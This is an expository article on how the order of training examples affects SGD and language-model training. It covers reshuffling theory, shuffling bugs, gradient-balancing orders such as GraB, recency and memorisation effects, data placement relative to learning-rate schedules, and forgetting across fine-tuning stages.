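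Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2021), in *Can Single-Shuffle SGD be Better than Reshuffling SGD and GD?*, conjectured that single shuffle is faster than reshuffling. In their proposed extension of the Recht–Ré inequality, single shuffle shrinks the average error at least as much as reshuffling, and reshuffling at least as much as independent draws. They restricted the claim to matrices close to the identity, which correspond to small learning rates.

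Peng settled this problem in July 2026. The second link holds, as described above, but the first fails for three examples and two epochs, however close the matrices are to the identity. In a counterexample whose matrices shrink errors by at most 19% per update, both procedures leave about 53% of the largest error after two epochs, and the two figures differ by only about 0.00000005.

The refutation removes a theoretical argument for single shuffle but gives no practical argument against it. Reshuffling is the better default for training over many epochs if it adds little overhead. If it would slow down data loading, one thorough shuffle is a reasonable substitute.

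### What carries over to neural networks

Neural networks' training losses aren't convex, so none of these convergence rates applies to them. Li's result allows the losses of individual examples to be nonconvex but still requires their average to be strongly convex.

The cancellation doesn't depend on convexity, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. However, it is close to complete only if the model moves little in an epoch. In the image experiment by Smith and colleagues, the number of batches times the learning rate was about 24. If the convex theory is any guide, reshuffling does little to reduce noise in such a run at that learning rate unless the curvature is below about 0.04. The benefit could appear late in training, when most schedules shrink the learning rate towards zero.

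In single-pass training, random reshuffling and single shuffle are the same procedure. Liu's lower bound rules out a gain in noise, because with K = 1 its condition becomes ηnL ≥ 1, so the minimum is 1. The strongest reason to shuffle a single pass without replacement is that independent draws would leave 37% of an expensive text collection unused. Independent draws remain standard when the developer wants a formal privacy guarantee, because the usual privacy accounting assumes them.

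Developers of language models often pool several copies of the data and shuffle them together. Any one stretch of training then covers fewer distinct documents than it would if each copy were shuffled separately and used in turn. With four copies, each quarter of the run misses about 32% of the documents (0.75 to the fourth power), though every document still appears four times over the whole run.

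### Shuffling faults and how they show

The most damaging mistake is to train on a sorted file without shuffling. Datasets often arrive grouped by class, date or source, and PyTorch's basic data loader doesn't shuffle by default. In the averaging example with fifty 0s followed by fifty 1s, θ ended near 0.995, close to the last block's average of 1 rather than the dataset's average of 0.5. A classifier trained on data sorted by class tends to over-predict whichever class came last. Its training loss can look good while the class stays the same, because predicting the current class is easy, and then jump whenever the class changes, but accuracy on held-out data stays poor.

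A shuffle buffer that is too small only partly shuffles the data. Programs that stream data from disk often can't reorder the whole dataset, so they hold some examples in memory, pick one at random, and replace it with the next from the file. Suppose a file holds a million examples sorted into ten equal classes, and the buffer holds 10,000. The first 90,000 examples sent to the model all come from the first class, because the second class hasn't entered the buffer yet. The loss then rises and falls in waves that line up with the blocks in the file. Shuffling the file once before training fixes this. Reading from many randomly chosen files at once also helps, if the files aren't all sorted the same way.

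Reusing the same seed in every epoch turns random reshuffling into single shuffle without any error message. This happens when the code resets the random generator at the start of each epoch, or when a PyTorch multi-GPU program doesn't pass the epoch number to the distributed sampler. The usual sign is a loss curve with the same small bumps at the same positions in every epoch. Accuracy may drop only slightly, but if the reset also covers data augmentation, each image gets the same random alterations in every epoch and the augmentation loses most of its value.

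When training on several machines, if each machine shuffles the full dataset with its own seed and then takes its assigned slice, the slices overlap. Some examples appear several times in an epoch and others not at all, much as in sampling with replacement. The loss curve usually still looks normal.

Logging the identifier of every example for two epochs catches all of these faults. Each identifier should appear once per epoch, apart from a few that the loader drops or repeats to fill the last batch. The order should differ between the two epochs, and an example's position in the epoch should be unrelated to its position in the file. Checking the class mix of the batches is quicker. With ten equally common classes and batches of 256, each class should usually appear between about 16 and 35 times in a batch.

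## Finding orders that beat random shuffling

Each example's gradient deviates from the average gradient. In a random order, these deviations cancel by the end of the epoch, but halfway through an epoch of 10,000 examples their sum is typically about 50 times as large as a single deviation. A well-chosen order can keep the sum much smaller throughout the epoch, and several methods try to find such an order.

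### The herding problem

In the expansion of an epoch, the second-order term multiplies each example's Hessian by the sum of the gradients before it. A centred gradient is an example's gradient minus the average gradient. If the running sum of centred gradients stays small, the model stays close to the path it would follow using full-dataset gradients, so training computes each new gradient near that path.

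In *GraB*, Lu, Guo and De Sa (2022) connected this goal to a known mathematical puzzle, the herding problem. Given vectors that add up to zero, the task is to find the order that keeps the size of the largest running sum as small as possible. For example, the order +2, +1, −1, −2 gives running sums of 2, 3, 2 and 0, so the largest has size 3. The order +1, −2, +2, −1 gives 1, −1, 1 and 0, so the largest has size 1, which is the best possible. The average of this largest size over all 24 orders is 2.25.

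The averaging example with fifty 0s, fifty 1s and a learning rate of 0.1 shows what a good order can achieve.

| Order | Largest running sum | Typical error at the end of an epoch |
|---|---|---|
| All 0s, then all 1s | 25 | 0.495 |
| Random reshuffling | about 4 | 0.104 |
| 0, 1, repeated | 0.5 | 0.026 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0, repeated | 0.5 | 0.003 |

The largest running sum is a useful target, but it doesn't determine the error. The last two orders have the same largest running sum, yet their errors differ about tenfold. When 0, 1 repeats, the running sum always moves to the same side of zero, while when 0, 1, 1, 0 repeats, it alternates between the two sides.

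### How GraB builds an order

The obvious approach is to store every gradient from the last epoch, then greedily pick the one that keeps the running sum smallest, repeating until all are ordered. This takes a lot of memory, nearly 2 GB for a simple classifier with 7,850 parameters and 60,000 training images. The running time also grows with the square of the number of examples.

GraB, short for gradient balancing, avoids storing the gradients. For each example in an epoch, it does the following:

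1. Compute the gradient and make the usual update.
2. Subtract the previous epoch's average gradient, because the current average isn't known until the epoch ends.
3. Give the result a plus or a minus sign, whichever keeps a running signed sum shorter.
4. If the sign is plus, put the example in the next free place at the front of the next epoch's order. If it is minus, use the next free place at the back.

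Here is one pass over the four numbers, starting from the bad order and giving ties a minus:

| Number | Sign | Signed sum | Place in the next order |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | − | −2 | 4th |
| +1 | + | −1 | 1st |
| −1 | − | 0 | 3rd |
| −2 | − | 2 | 2nd |

The new order is +1, −2, −1, +2, and its largest running sum is 2 instead of 3. A second pass gives −1, +2, −2, +1, which reaches the minimum of 1.

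The method works because adding the plain running sum to the signed one cancels every number with a minus and doubles every number with a plus, so the plus numbers sum to half of that total. If the largest plain sum is H and the largest signed sum is A, no running sum at the front of the new order can exceed (H + A)/2. The same limit applies at the back, counting from the end, because the whole list adds up to zero. Repeated passes push the largest running sum down towards A. GraB makes one pass per epoch, and the gradients change between passes, so it is always improving a slightly outdated order.

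It stores only three extra vectors, each with one number per parameter: the signed sum, the old average and the new average. Lu and colleagues calculate that this takes less than 1% of the memory that greedy ordering needed in their tests.

### What the proofs guarantee

Lu and colleagues compare the rates for n examples and K epochs. In the row for nonconvex losses, the error is the mean squared length of the gradient. In the other row, the error is the excess loss, and the loss is assumed to satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires it to be steep wherever it is well above its minimum.

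| Loss | Random reshuffling | GraB |
|---|---|---|
| Nonconvex | 1/(n^(1/3) K^(2/3)) + 1/K | 1/(nK)^(2/3) + 1/K |
| PL condition | 1/(nK²) | 1/(nK)² |

Both nonconvex rates contain the same 1/K term, which is the largest term in each, ignoring constants, until there are more epochs than examples. The two guarantees are therefore about the same for ordinary training runs. Under the PL condition, GraB's rate is better by a factor of n. If the average loss is also strongly convex and its Hessian changes smoothly, the rate Li proved for reshuffling reduces this advantage to about n/K.

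The proofs also require a learning rate of at most 1/(nL), so the model can move only a little in each epoch.

Cha, Lee and Yun (2023), in *Tighter Lower Bounds for Shuffling SGD*, asked whether any other way of choosing orders could beat GraB. They constructed a strongly convex problem with four parameters on which every sequence of orders, at any constant learning rate, leaves an error of at least a constant times 1/(nK)². This matches GraB's dependence on n and K. They also matched its dependence on L/μ, but only when L/μ is at least 8n and training runs for very many epochs. Even for 104 examples, the smallest dataset the theorem covers, it requires about 245,000 epochs.

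Under the PL condition, GraB's guarantee is better than random reshuffling's only if the model has fewer parameters than the dataset has examples, which is often false for neural networks. *GraB-sampler*, a 2023 paper on a PyTorch version of the method, therefore goes too far in describing GraB as guaranteed to outperform random reshuffling. GraB's upper bound on the error also depends on the number of parameters, d, though this is not shown explicitly. Cha and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, the largest running sum must grow at least as fast as the square root of d, and the bound contains the square of that sum, which adds a factor of d.

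This worst case may be too pessimistic if the gradients vary mainly in a few directions. *Low-Rank Thinning* (Carrell, Gong and colleagues, 2025) presents a reordering rule and an analysis that take advantage of this.

### When a better order exists at all

The possible gain depends heavily on the problem. Rajput, Lee and Papailiopoulos (2021), in *Permutation-Based SGD*, proved that for smooth, strongly convex problems with one parameter and convex individual losses, some sequence of orders makes the error shrink exponentially with the number of epochs. With random orders, the error shrinks only as a power of that number. The proof doesn't give an efficient way to find the better orders.

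With as few as two parameters, exponential convergence can be impossible. One example has the losses x²/2 − x + y and y²/2 − y + x, whose average is lowest at x = y = 0. Starting from there, one epoch with learning rate η moves the model to (0, η²) or (η², 0), depending on the order. Either way, x + y grows by η², and over many epochs x + y settles at η whatever orders are used. Choosing the order can't remove this error, but lowering the learning rate shrinks it.

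### Reversing the order and shuffling blocks

Rajput and colleagues also proposed FlipFlop, which needs no gradient information. Every second epoch reverses the previous epoch's order, so examples whose influence had faded by the end of one epoch come late in the next. In the averaging example with one 0 and one 1, alternating the two orders gives an error of 0.003, compared with 0.009 for random reshuffling and 0.026 for single shuffle. But if all fifty 0s come before the fifty 1s, reversal leaves the error at 0.495, because the examples in the first half of each epoch lose their influence during the second half.

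For strongly convex quadratic losses, FlipFlop improves reshuffling's convergence rate from 1/(nK)² + 1/(nK³) to 1/(nK)² + 1/(nK⁵). In Lu and colleagues' experiments, it performed about the same as ordinary reshuffling.

In *Learning to Shuffle*, Nguyen, Phan and Kalagnanam (2026) had a language model write and refine shuffling programs. The resulting rule uses the drop in training loss over the last epoch to choose between shuffling whole blocks of neighbouring examples and reshuffling everything. It also sometimes reverses the order.

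They argue that shuffling blocks helps because the average gradients of blocks vary less than the gradients of single examples. But their formulas compare k blocks with k single examples, which contain less data. For the same number of examples, shuffling blocks reduces noise only if the blocks are better balanced than random groups. In the averaging example, blocks of one 0 and one 1 all have the same average, so there is no variation between them. Blocks of two equal numbers roughly double the variance of the running average compared with ordinary reshuffling.

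Their theory of reversal has a similar gap. It applies to averaging the endpoints of two passes from the same starting point, one in each order, which cancels the order effect at η² but takes twice the computation. The discovered rule only reverses some epochs, without averaging, and the experiments test the rule only as a whole.

The measured gains were small. After 100 epochs at a fixed learning rate, the best training loss on a9a, a standard classification dataset, was 0.3547, compared with 0.3584 for random reshuffling. With a shrinking learning rate, random reshuffling did better on a breast cancer dataset, and single shuffle did better on the MNIST handwritten digits. Nguyen and colleagues report only training loss, so the results don't show whether the models did better on new data.

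### Experiments with GraB

Lu and colleagues tested GraB on four tasks: training a linear classifier on MNIST, a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images, and a recurrent language model on two million words of Wikipedia text, and fine-tuning BERT-Tiny, a small language model. GraB generally reduced both training and validation loss faster than random reshuffling, even with the settings they had tuned for reshuffling. They plot these gains but don't quantify the speed-up. Greedy ordering made similar progress per epoch but took longer, and it ran out of memory on BERT-Tiny.

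The experiments used the simple sign rule described above, but the proof relies on a randomised rule that needs an extra setting. In simulations with fixed vectors, the two rules gave similar results after ten passes. The experiments also used momentum, which the proof doesn't cover.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a good order can be reused. They saved the order from the final epoch and trained a new model with it from the start. This worked about as well as GraB for the linear classifier but not for the convolutional network. Their explanation is that a good order depends on which minimum the model is approaching, and a convex problem has only one. A developer therefore can't compute a good order for a dataset once and distribute it with the data.

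GraB also needs separate gradients for individual examples or small groups, but standard training code usually computes only the average over a batch. Reordering fixed batches avoids this problem but leaves fewer items to arrange, which reduces the benefit. Lu and colleagues instead processed small groups one at a time and added up their gradients before each update.

### Coordinating several machines

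Large training runs split the data among many processors, called workers. If each worker balances only its own examples, the leftover sums can add up across workers. *Coordinating Distributed Example Orders for Provably Accelerated Training* (Cooper, Guo and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with CD-GraB, in which a central server keeps one signed sum for all the workers.

In CD-GraB, the server takes two consecutive gradients from a worker, subtracts one from the other, and chooses a sign for the difference. The first example gets that sign and the second gets the opposite. Because the average gradient cancels in the subtraction, the method doesn't need the previous epoch's average, which becomes unreliable at large learning rates. Each worker then reorders its own examples, and no data moves between workers.

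CD-GraB outperformed distributed random reshuffling on mortgage data, Wikipedia text and time-series forecasting, in both epochs and elapsed time. In tests on CIFAR-10 with up to 64 simulated workers, the versions without coordination performed more like random reshuffling as the number of workers grew, which is good evidence that the shared sum matters.

### Backward SGD

*How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (Dherin, Avelin and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of putting each new batch at the start of the sequence instead of the end. Ordinary SGD applies batch 1, then batch 2, then batch 3. Backward SGD restarts from the initial parameters at every step and applies all the batches so far in reverse order, so step 3 applies batch 3, then 2, then 1.

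Near a minimum, each update typically brings starting points closer together. In ordinary SGD, the newest batch acts last and has its full effect, so at a constant learning rate the model keeps moving around. Backward SGD applies the newest batch first, so all the older batches then shrink its effect and the model settles at a single point.

That point isn't necessarily the minimum. In the averaging example with independent draws, the first 20 examples determine 88% of the final value, which has a typical error of 0.115, the same as for ordinary SGD. Dherin and colleagues prove more generally that the points where backward SGD settles have the same distribution as those ordinary SGD visits in the long run. The method makes training more stable but doesn't make the final model better on average.

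The method also needs much more compute than ordinary SGD. Step 5,000 alone processes 5,000 batches, and all 5,000 steps together take about 12.5 million updates, 2,500 times as many as ordinary SGD. Producing only the last model would take 5,000 updates, but with randomly drawn batches this is just an ordinary run on a reversed list. Dherin and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and leave efficient versions to future work.

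### When the effort pays

GraB is most promising for a small model that trains for many epochs on a modest dataset, especially if the loss is convex and separate gradients take little compute. Even then, it should be compared with random reshuffling on both elapsed time and epochs, with each method at its best learning rate.

GraB doesn't help when a model is trained in a single pass over a large text collection, because it only produces an order for the next epoch. With four passes, it could improve the last three, but each order would rely on gradients from an earlier version of the model. Its three extra vectors would also take 84 GB of memory for a model with 7 billion parameters, at four bytes per number.

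There is little evidence from language models. Cooper and colleagues report that balancing also worked when they trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with AdamW, but their theory covers only SGD. They didn't have the budget to pretrain a large model, and they put little emphasis on fine-tuning because it often takes only a couple of epochs.

For labelled data, an option that takes less compute is to spread the classes or sources evenly through each epoch. Choosing this order requires no gradients, and the method works even in a single pass. It should help most when examples from the same group have similar gradients, as the 0s and 1s do in the averaging example.

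## Deciding when in training an example is seen

Spreading the classes or sources evenly through an epoch keeps any one of them from coming mostly at the end. Examples near the end of training usually influence the finished model more than earlier ones, which is called the recency effect. When the task is to estimate an average, we can calculate the exact size of this effect with simple algebra.

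### The weight of each position

Each example is again a number a with loss (θ − a)²/2. An update with learning rate η changes θ to

(1 − η)θ + ηa

Each update gives the new example a weight of η and multiplies the weight of every earlier example by 1 − η. An example seen k steps before the end therefore finishes with weight η(1 − η)^k. At η = 0.01, the last example has a weight of 1%, and an example 69 steps earlier has half that. The last 300 examples have 95% of the total weight, even in a run of a million updates. In a classifier, the most recent batches can also raise accuracy for some groups of people and lower it for others, with little change in the average.

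The effect disappears if update number t instead uses a step size of 1/t. Example i enters with weight 1/i, and the later updates multiply this by i/(i + 1), then (i + 1)/(i + 2), and so on up to (T − 1)/T, where T is the number of updates. The factors cancel to leave a final weight of 1/T for every example, so θ is the plain average and the order of the examples does not affect it.

For any other schedule, the final weight of example i is

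η_i × (1 − η_{i+1}) × … × (1 − η_T)

An example seen at a high learning rate starts with a large weight, but high rates in later updates reduce that weight. The table shows the share of the final θ that comes from each part of a run of 10,000 updates.

| Learning rate | First 60% | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% | Last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
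| 1/t | 60.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Straight line from 0.01 to 0 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 12.4% | 47.1% | 39.3% |
| 0.01, then 0.0001 after 70% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 7.8% | 8.6% | 9.5% |

So the learning-rate schedule sets the weight of each position, and the last position doesn't always have the most. With the straight-line schedule, the weight peaks about 1,000 updates before the end, because the learning rate is almost zero when the model sees the final examples. The sudden drop in the last row preserves the effect of the examples seen just before it.

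### Scoring a finished model on its own training data

A neural network has no such exact weights, but Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measure something similar in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. They compute the finished model's loss on every training batch and plot it against the batch's position in training. They call the result the training re-evaluation curve. If the training data was shuffled, batches at different positions are equally hard on average, so a dip in the curve marks data that the model retained better.

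The averaging formula helps to predict where the dip will be. AdamW shrinks all the parameters slightly at every update, a step called weight decay. If λ is the weight-decay setting, the shrinking factor is 1 − ηλ, so the final parameters are a weighted sum of all the updates. The weights follow the formula above with ηλ in place of η. Bergsma and colleagues summarise them with a timescale:

τ = B/(ηλD)

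B is the batch size in tokens and D is the total number of training tokens. τ is roughly the fraction of the run over which AdamW averages its updates. With batches of a million tokens, 100 billion tokens in total, a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, τ is 0.1. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the updates with the most weight in the average come about √τ of the run before the end, which is 32% in this example.

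Real curves dip later than that. An early update suited the parameters as they were then, and it becomes less useful as training moves them elsewhere. Bergsma and colleagues allow for this by predicting the shape of the curve as

1 − √c × t^m

where c is the AdamW weight at that position, t is the fraction of training completed, and m is a fitted number. With m = 1, for illustration, the dip in the example moves from 32% to about 21% before the end. They fitted a rule for m on models with 111 million parameters, using τ and the number of training tokens per parameter. The predicted shapes had a correlation of about 0.98 with the measured ones, even for models with 3.3 billion parameters.

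The study covered about 600 curves from models of 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. When τ and the tokens per parameter matched, the curves had nearly the same shape across a thousandfold range of training compute. More tokens per parameter made the dip shallower. Large changes to Adam's momentum settings hardly affected the shape, as expected if momentum only changes the weighting of the last few dozen batches.

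### Where to put the best data

Many developers save their best data for the end of pretraining. Bergsma and colleagues tested whether this is the best place for it by training 610-million-parameter models on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a mix rich in code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code mix in a different tenth of the run. Under all three schedules, the model with the lowest loss on new code was the one that saw the code mix in the tenth where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. With a schedule that cut the learning rate a hundredfold after 70% of training, the best place for the code mix was just before the cut, as in the last row of the table.

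They then trained a 3.9-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on 900 billion tokens, on 18 billion more. Placing 1.3 billion tokens of mathematics-rich text halfway through this extra training worked better than placing it at the end, at all three learning rates they tried. The gains were small, and at the highest learning rate even the better placement left the model worse than before the extra training.

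Results from Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, fit the same account. Meta reported that ending training with the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks helped the 8-billion-parameter model a lot but did not help the 405-billion-parameter model. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final phase lasted only about three updates, at a learning rate close to zero, so it could retain almost nothing. That is a good reason to expect no gain, though a stronger model may also have had less to learn from those questions.

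The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two learning-rate schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. The curated data helped when the learning rate stayed high until that last 10% and then fell. It slightly lowered the score with a cosine schedule, whose learning rate is already low by then. A developer who changes the learning-rate schedule should therefore reconsider where the best data goes, as the title of another paper suggests, *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026).

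The curve can be used to rank positions within one training recipe, but Bergsma and colleagues found it a poor guide to which of two recipes is better, because a deep dip can just mean that the model memorised more. An earlier paper by the same group, *Straight to Zero* (2025), found that models overfitted strongly to the last part of their data when the learning rate stayed constant or fell only to a tenth of its peak. Models whose learning rate fell to zero did not overfit in this way, and they had lower loss on new text.

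### A flat curve can hide forgetting

A re-evaluation curve can be flat even if the model has forgotten some of its training data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured the trace that copies of documents left in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. At the end of training, the trace was about equally strong for copies from anywhere in the first 90% of the run. But checkpoints saved during training showed that the trace of the earliest copies had fallen to at most 21% of its peak, compared with 82% for the latest. The early copies had left larger traces at first, probably because the learning rate was higher then.

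Averaging with a step size of 1/t also gives every example the same final weight, even though each example's weight shrinks after it is seen. Example 100 enters with a weight of 1% and loses 99% of it by update 10,000, when every example has a weight of 0.01%. This balance depends on the step-size schedule, so a run of OLMo 2 with a different schedule might not have produced a flat curve.

Experiments that control the timing find a recency effect, meaning that examples seen later in training have a stronger influence on the trained model. *Hubble* (2025), a set of language models built for studying memorisation, includes models that saw certain inserted texts only early or only late in training. Memorisation was weaker in the models that saw the texts early. In other runs, memorisation of texts inserted 256 times rose until the insertions stopped and then declined. *Learning Under Forgetting*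 (2026) kept the samples and their counts identical across 120 short runs of a small network and changed only when the extra repetitions came. Late repetitions left stronger associations than early ones, and the size of the gap depended on how strongly the experiment made the network's learning fade.

This favours placing private or copyrighted text early if the developer has to include it, but early placement offers only weak protection. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, cites evidence that models absorb text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, so there may be no simple rule for the safest position. Outsiders can also use the traces that remain to test whether one model derives from another, by checking how well it has memorised the data from each point in the other's training.

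### Traces of training order inside the model

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model's internal activity also reflects when it learned something. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias, so that the model couldn't answer from its earlier training. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on the data for one group after another, for five epochs each.

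Afterwards, they asked the model a new kind of question about each alias and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text. The average activations of the six groups lay roughly along a straight line, in the order of training. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could tell the first group from the sixth with over 90% accuracy on people who weren't in the probe's training data. Guessing would score 50%. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones.

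Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a model in two stages and then fine-tuned it to identify which stage an alias came from. It was right for 79.8% of the aliases that were not in the fine-tuning data. The model can therefore use information about when an alias appeared in training, but the experiment doesn't show that models do so without such fine-tuning.

They tested several simpler explanations:

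- **The date of first exposure.** Training again on one of the earlier groups moved that group to the "most recent" end of the line, which rules this out.
- **The size and spread of the activations.** They selected data so that six such statistics had the same joint distribution in both groups. At most positions in the text, the probe did about as well as one trained on a random selection of the same size.
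- **The model's confidence.** Matching seven statistics of its outputs made little difference either. Measures based on sampled continuations lowered accuracy by a few percentage points.
- **Repetition.** One-epoch stages with five times as many different examples gave the same result.

Recency alone doesn't explain where a group lies on the line. Training one group for 15 epochs instead of five also moved it towards the recent end. After 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed together, when every group was equally recent, the probe still reached about 63%. Position on the line may partly reflect how familiar an alias is, since aliases the model had never seen lay at the opposite end from the most recent ones.

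The trace is also much weaker for individual examples. When every person appeared in both training stages, with different questions in each, probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased that signal. The main effect appeared in other models of up to 8 billion parameters. All of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on artificial aliases, so it is still unclear whether pretraining leaves a similar trace.

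### Pretraining in chronological order

Facts change over time, so a developer might want the newest text to influence a model most. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 6 billion parameters, each on 2.5 trillion tokens of web pages. One received the pages shuffled, and the other received yearly collections in chronological order. They tested both on more than 7,000 questions whose answers change from year to year, such as who coached a particular basketball team.

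The chronological model was behind in general ability for much of the run but roughly caught up in the final third. Finishing the 2021 checkpoint on text from 2024 instead of 2021 raised its general score from 71.7% to 73.2%, so part of the lag seems to come from poorer data in the older collections.

The two models differed a lot in their knowledge of dated facts. The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance on 2024, even though its data included that year. The chronological model did best on recent years but lost some older knowledge. Even so, on questions about 2024 it chose the right answer from two options only about 58% of the time.

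The comparison is flawed because the shuffled data covered 2020 to 2024, while the chronological data covered 2018 to 2025. Only the chronological model was trained on pages from 2025, many of which would also mention events of 2024. But if each model's data was spread evenly over its years, the shuffled model was trained on about 500 billion tokens from 2024 and the chronological model on only about 315 billion, so a shortage of recent text is unlikely to explain the shuffled model's poor score. Fabre and colleagues suggest that the shuffled model favors older facts because they recur in successive web collections.

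Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, avoided this mismatch by generating artificial biographies and training models on the same records in chronological and shuffled order. In the chronological version, each person's records ran from 2000 to 2024. Models trained in this order answered questions about the latest facts well but forgot the earlier ones, whereas models trained on shuffled records could answer questions about every year.

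Their explanation is that a person's job rarely changes between neighbouring records. A model trained on the records in chronological order can therefore predict the job correctly without using the year. Shuffling puts different jobs for the same person close together in training, so the model has to use the year to tell them apart.

Unexpectedly, the chronological models also needed 27% to 58% fewer fine-tuning steps to learn a new or corrected fact, mainly because the new fact produced a larger gradient at the start. Zhao and Zhu then combined the two orders by shuffling the older records and keeping only the recent ones in chronological order. The resulting model answered questions about both periods well and needed 16% to 44% fewer steps per update than a fully shuffled one. This looks better than strict chronological order, but they trained only small models from scratch, with up to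 682 million parameters.

### Sorting by difficulty

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) kept the training samples fixed and sorted them by the age at which people learn the words, by how common the words are, or by how varied the verbs are. They trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens in each order, and a billion-parameter model in two of the orders.

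In a statistical model of the 14-million-parameter runs, training went through the same sequence of learning phases whatever the order of the examples, though the time spent in each phase differed. In the smallest models, random order gave noisier gradients. In models of up to 160 million parameters, it also led to a fault late in training, in which a few directions dominated the output layer and the loss began to rise again. These differences mostly disappeared by 410 million parameters.

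Sorting also changed a few language skills, improving some and worsening others. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question structure by about 9 percentage points on average, but not in the 410-million-parameter model. Reversing that order removed much of its advantage. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points.

Difficulty may not be the cause, because sorting also changed when each source appeared. The frequency order, for example, put more code early and more general web text late. *Beyond Random Sampling* found that models trained on sorted text did better than models trained on the same text shuffled, but its main runs used only 10 to 20 billion tokens. Elgaar and Amiri saw little difference between orders at 10 to 60 billion tokens, and their clearest effects came much later in training, in models too small for most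 practical uses. Together, the two studies provide only weak support for sorting a large pretraining run by difficulty.

### When forgotten examples come back early

The recency effect predicts that a model gets steadily worse on an example until it sees the example again. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, found an exception. They fine-tuned a billion-parameter model on 100 news articles in a fixed cycle, taking ten gradient steps on each. In the second cycle, the loss on the first article rose until about the 60th article and then fell. By the time the first article came up again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. They call this anticipatory recovery. It didn't happen when they reshuffled the articles in every cycle.

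The model never saw two articles together, so it couldn't have learned their sequence from the text. More likely, repeatedly training on neighbouring articles makes the model's internal representations of them more alike, so an update on one also helps with the next. In support of this, training on an article helped the one before it nearly as much as the one after it. A simple model with random data and no language showed the same recovery.

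Larger models recovered more, and the effect also appeared in image models. With only one gradient step per article, as in ordinary training, the effect was slight and needed a higher learning rate. No one seems to have tested it since in a full pretraining run. It could matter to anyone who shuffles the data once and repeats that order for many epochs, because the model may appear to remember the batches due next better than those from the middle of the epoch.

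### Plotting retention for a training run

Measuring how well a model retains examples from different points in training requires the final model and a record of which examples went into each update. The measurement takes far less compute than training.

1. Pick batches from several hundred evenly spaced positions, including the first and last few percent of the run. If training lasted several epochs, use each example's last appearance.
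2. Compute the final model's loss on each batch, with dropout and data augmentation switched off.
3. Correct for difficulty. The best control is a second model trained with the same recipe and a different shuffle. Subtracting its loss on the same batches removes most of the variation in how hard they are. Without a second model, compare each batch with unseen text from the same source.
4. Average neighbouring batches, and plot the result against the fraction of training completed, with the learning rate on the same horizontal axis. Bergsma and colleagues usually average over 100 updates. If single batches vary by 0.05, averaging 100 of them reduces the noise to about 0.005.

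Because the second model saw the same examples at other positions, subtracting its loss shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its shape, provided that both runs shuffled the data thoroughly. If the mix of sources changed during the run, each source needs its own plot, because a move from web pages to code can look like a change in memory.

The OLMo 2 study found that the final model can't show how much it has forgotten, so it helps to repeat the measurement on a few checkpoints from the middle of the run. Zuo and colleagues compare a checkpoint's loss on the text just before it in the training order with its loss on the text just after it. The later text serves as a control because the checkpoint hasn't seen it. The gap between the two losses shows how much the model has retained, and measuring the gap for earlier text shows how quickly that memory fades.

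## Ordering tasks and stages in fine-tuning

A model fine-tuned on one dataset and then another can forget so much of the first that it loses a whole skill, an example of catastrophic forgetting. The later updates reduce the loss only on the new data, so they can change parameters that the earlier skill relied on.

The order of the datasets therefore affects which skills survive. N datasets can be arranged in N × (N − 1) × … × 1 orders, written N!. Three datasets have six orders, few enough for a developer to try them all, but six have 720, and 85 have more than 10¹²⁸. In *Does the Order of Fine-tuning Matter and Why?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on several intermediate programming tasks before a target task. Depending on the order, performance on the target rose by up to 6% or fell by up to 4%.

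### Forgetting in linear regression

Forgetting can be calculated exactly for simple linear models. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) studied models with so many parameters that many parameter settings fit each task perfectly. They assumed that at least one setting fits all the tasks. In these models, training on a task until its loss is zero moves the parameters to the nearest setting that fits that task.

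With two parameters and one example per task, the settings that fit a task form a straight line, and the lines of all the tasks cross at the shared solution. Suppose the model has just learned task 1, so it is on that task's line, one unit from the crossing point. Learning task 2 moves it to the nearest point on the other line. If the angle between the lines is α, the loss on task 1 rises from 0 to cos²α × sin²α, which is the squared distance back to its line. If training keeps alternating between the tasks, this loss after k stages (k even) is

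(cos²α)^(k−1) × sin²α

| Angle between the tasks | Loss on task 1 after one pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| 45° | 0.250 | 0.000001 |
| 80° | 0.029 | practically 0 |

After one pass through the tasks, moderately similar tasks interfere the most, because very similar tasks need almost the same parameters and unrelated tasks move the parameters in different directions. After many passes, nearly identical tasks have the highest loss. If each task's solutions are pictured as a line, the lines for two such tasks are almost parallel, so each move from one to the other brings the model only slightly closer to the crossing point, which solves both tasks.

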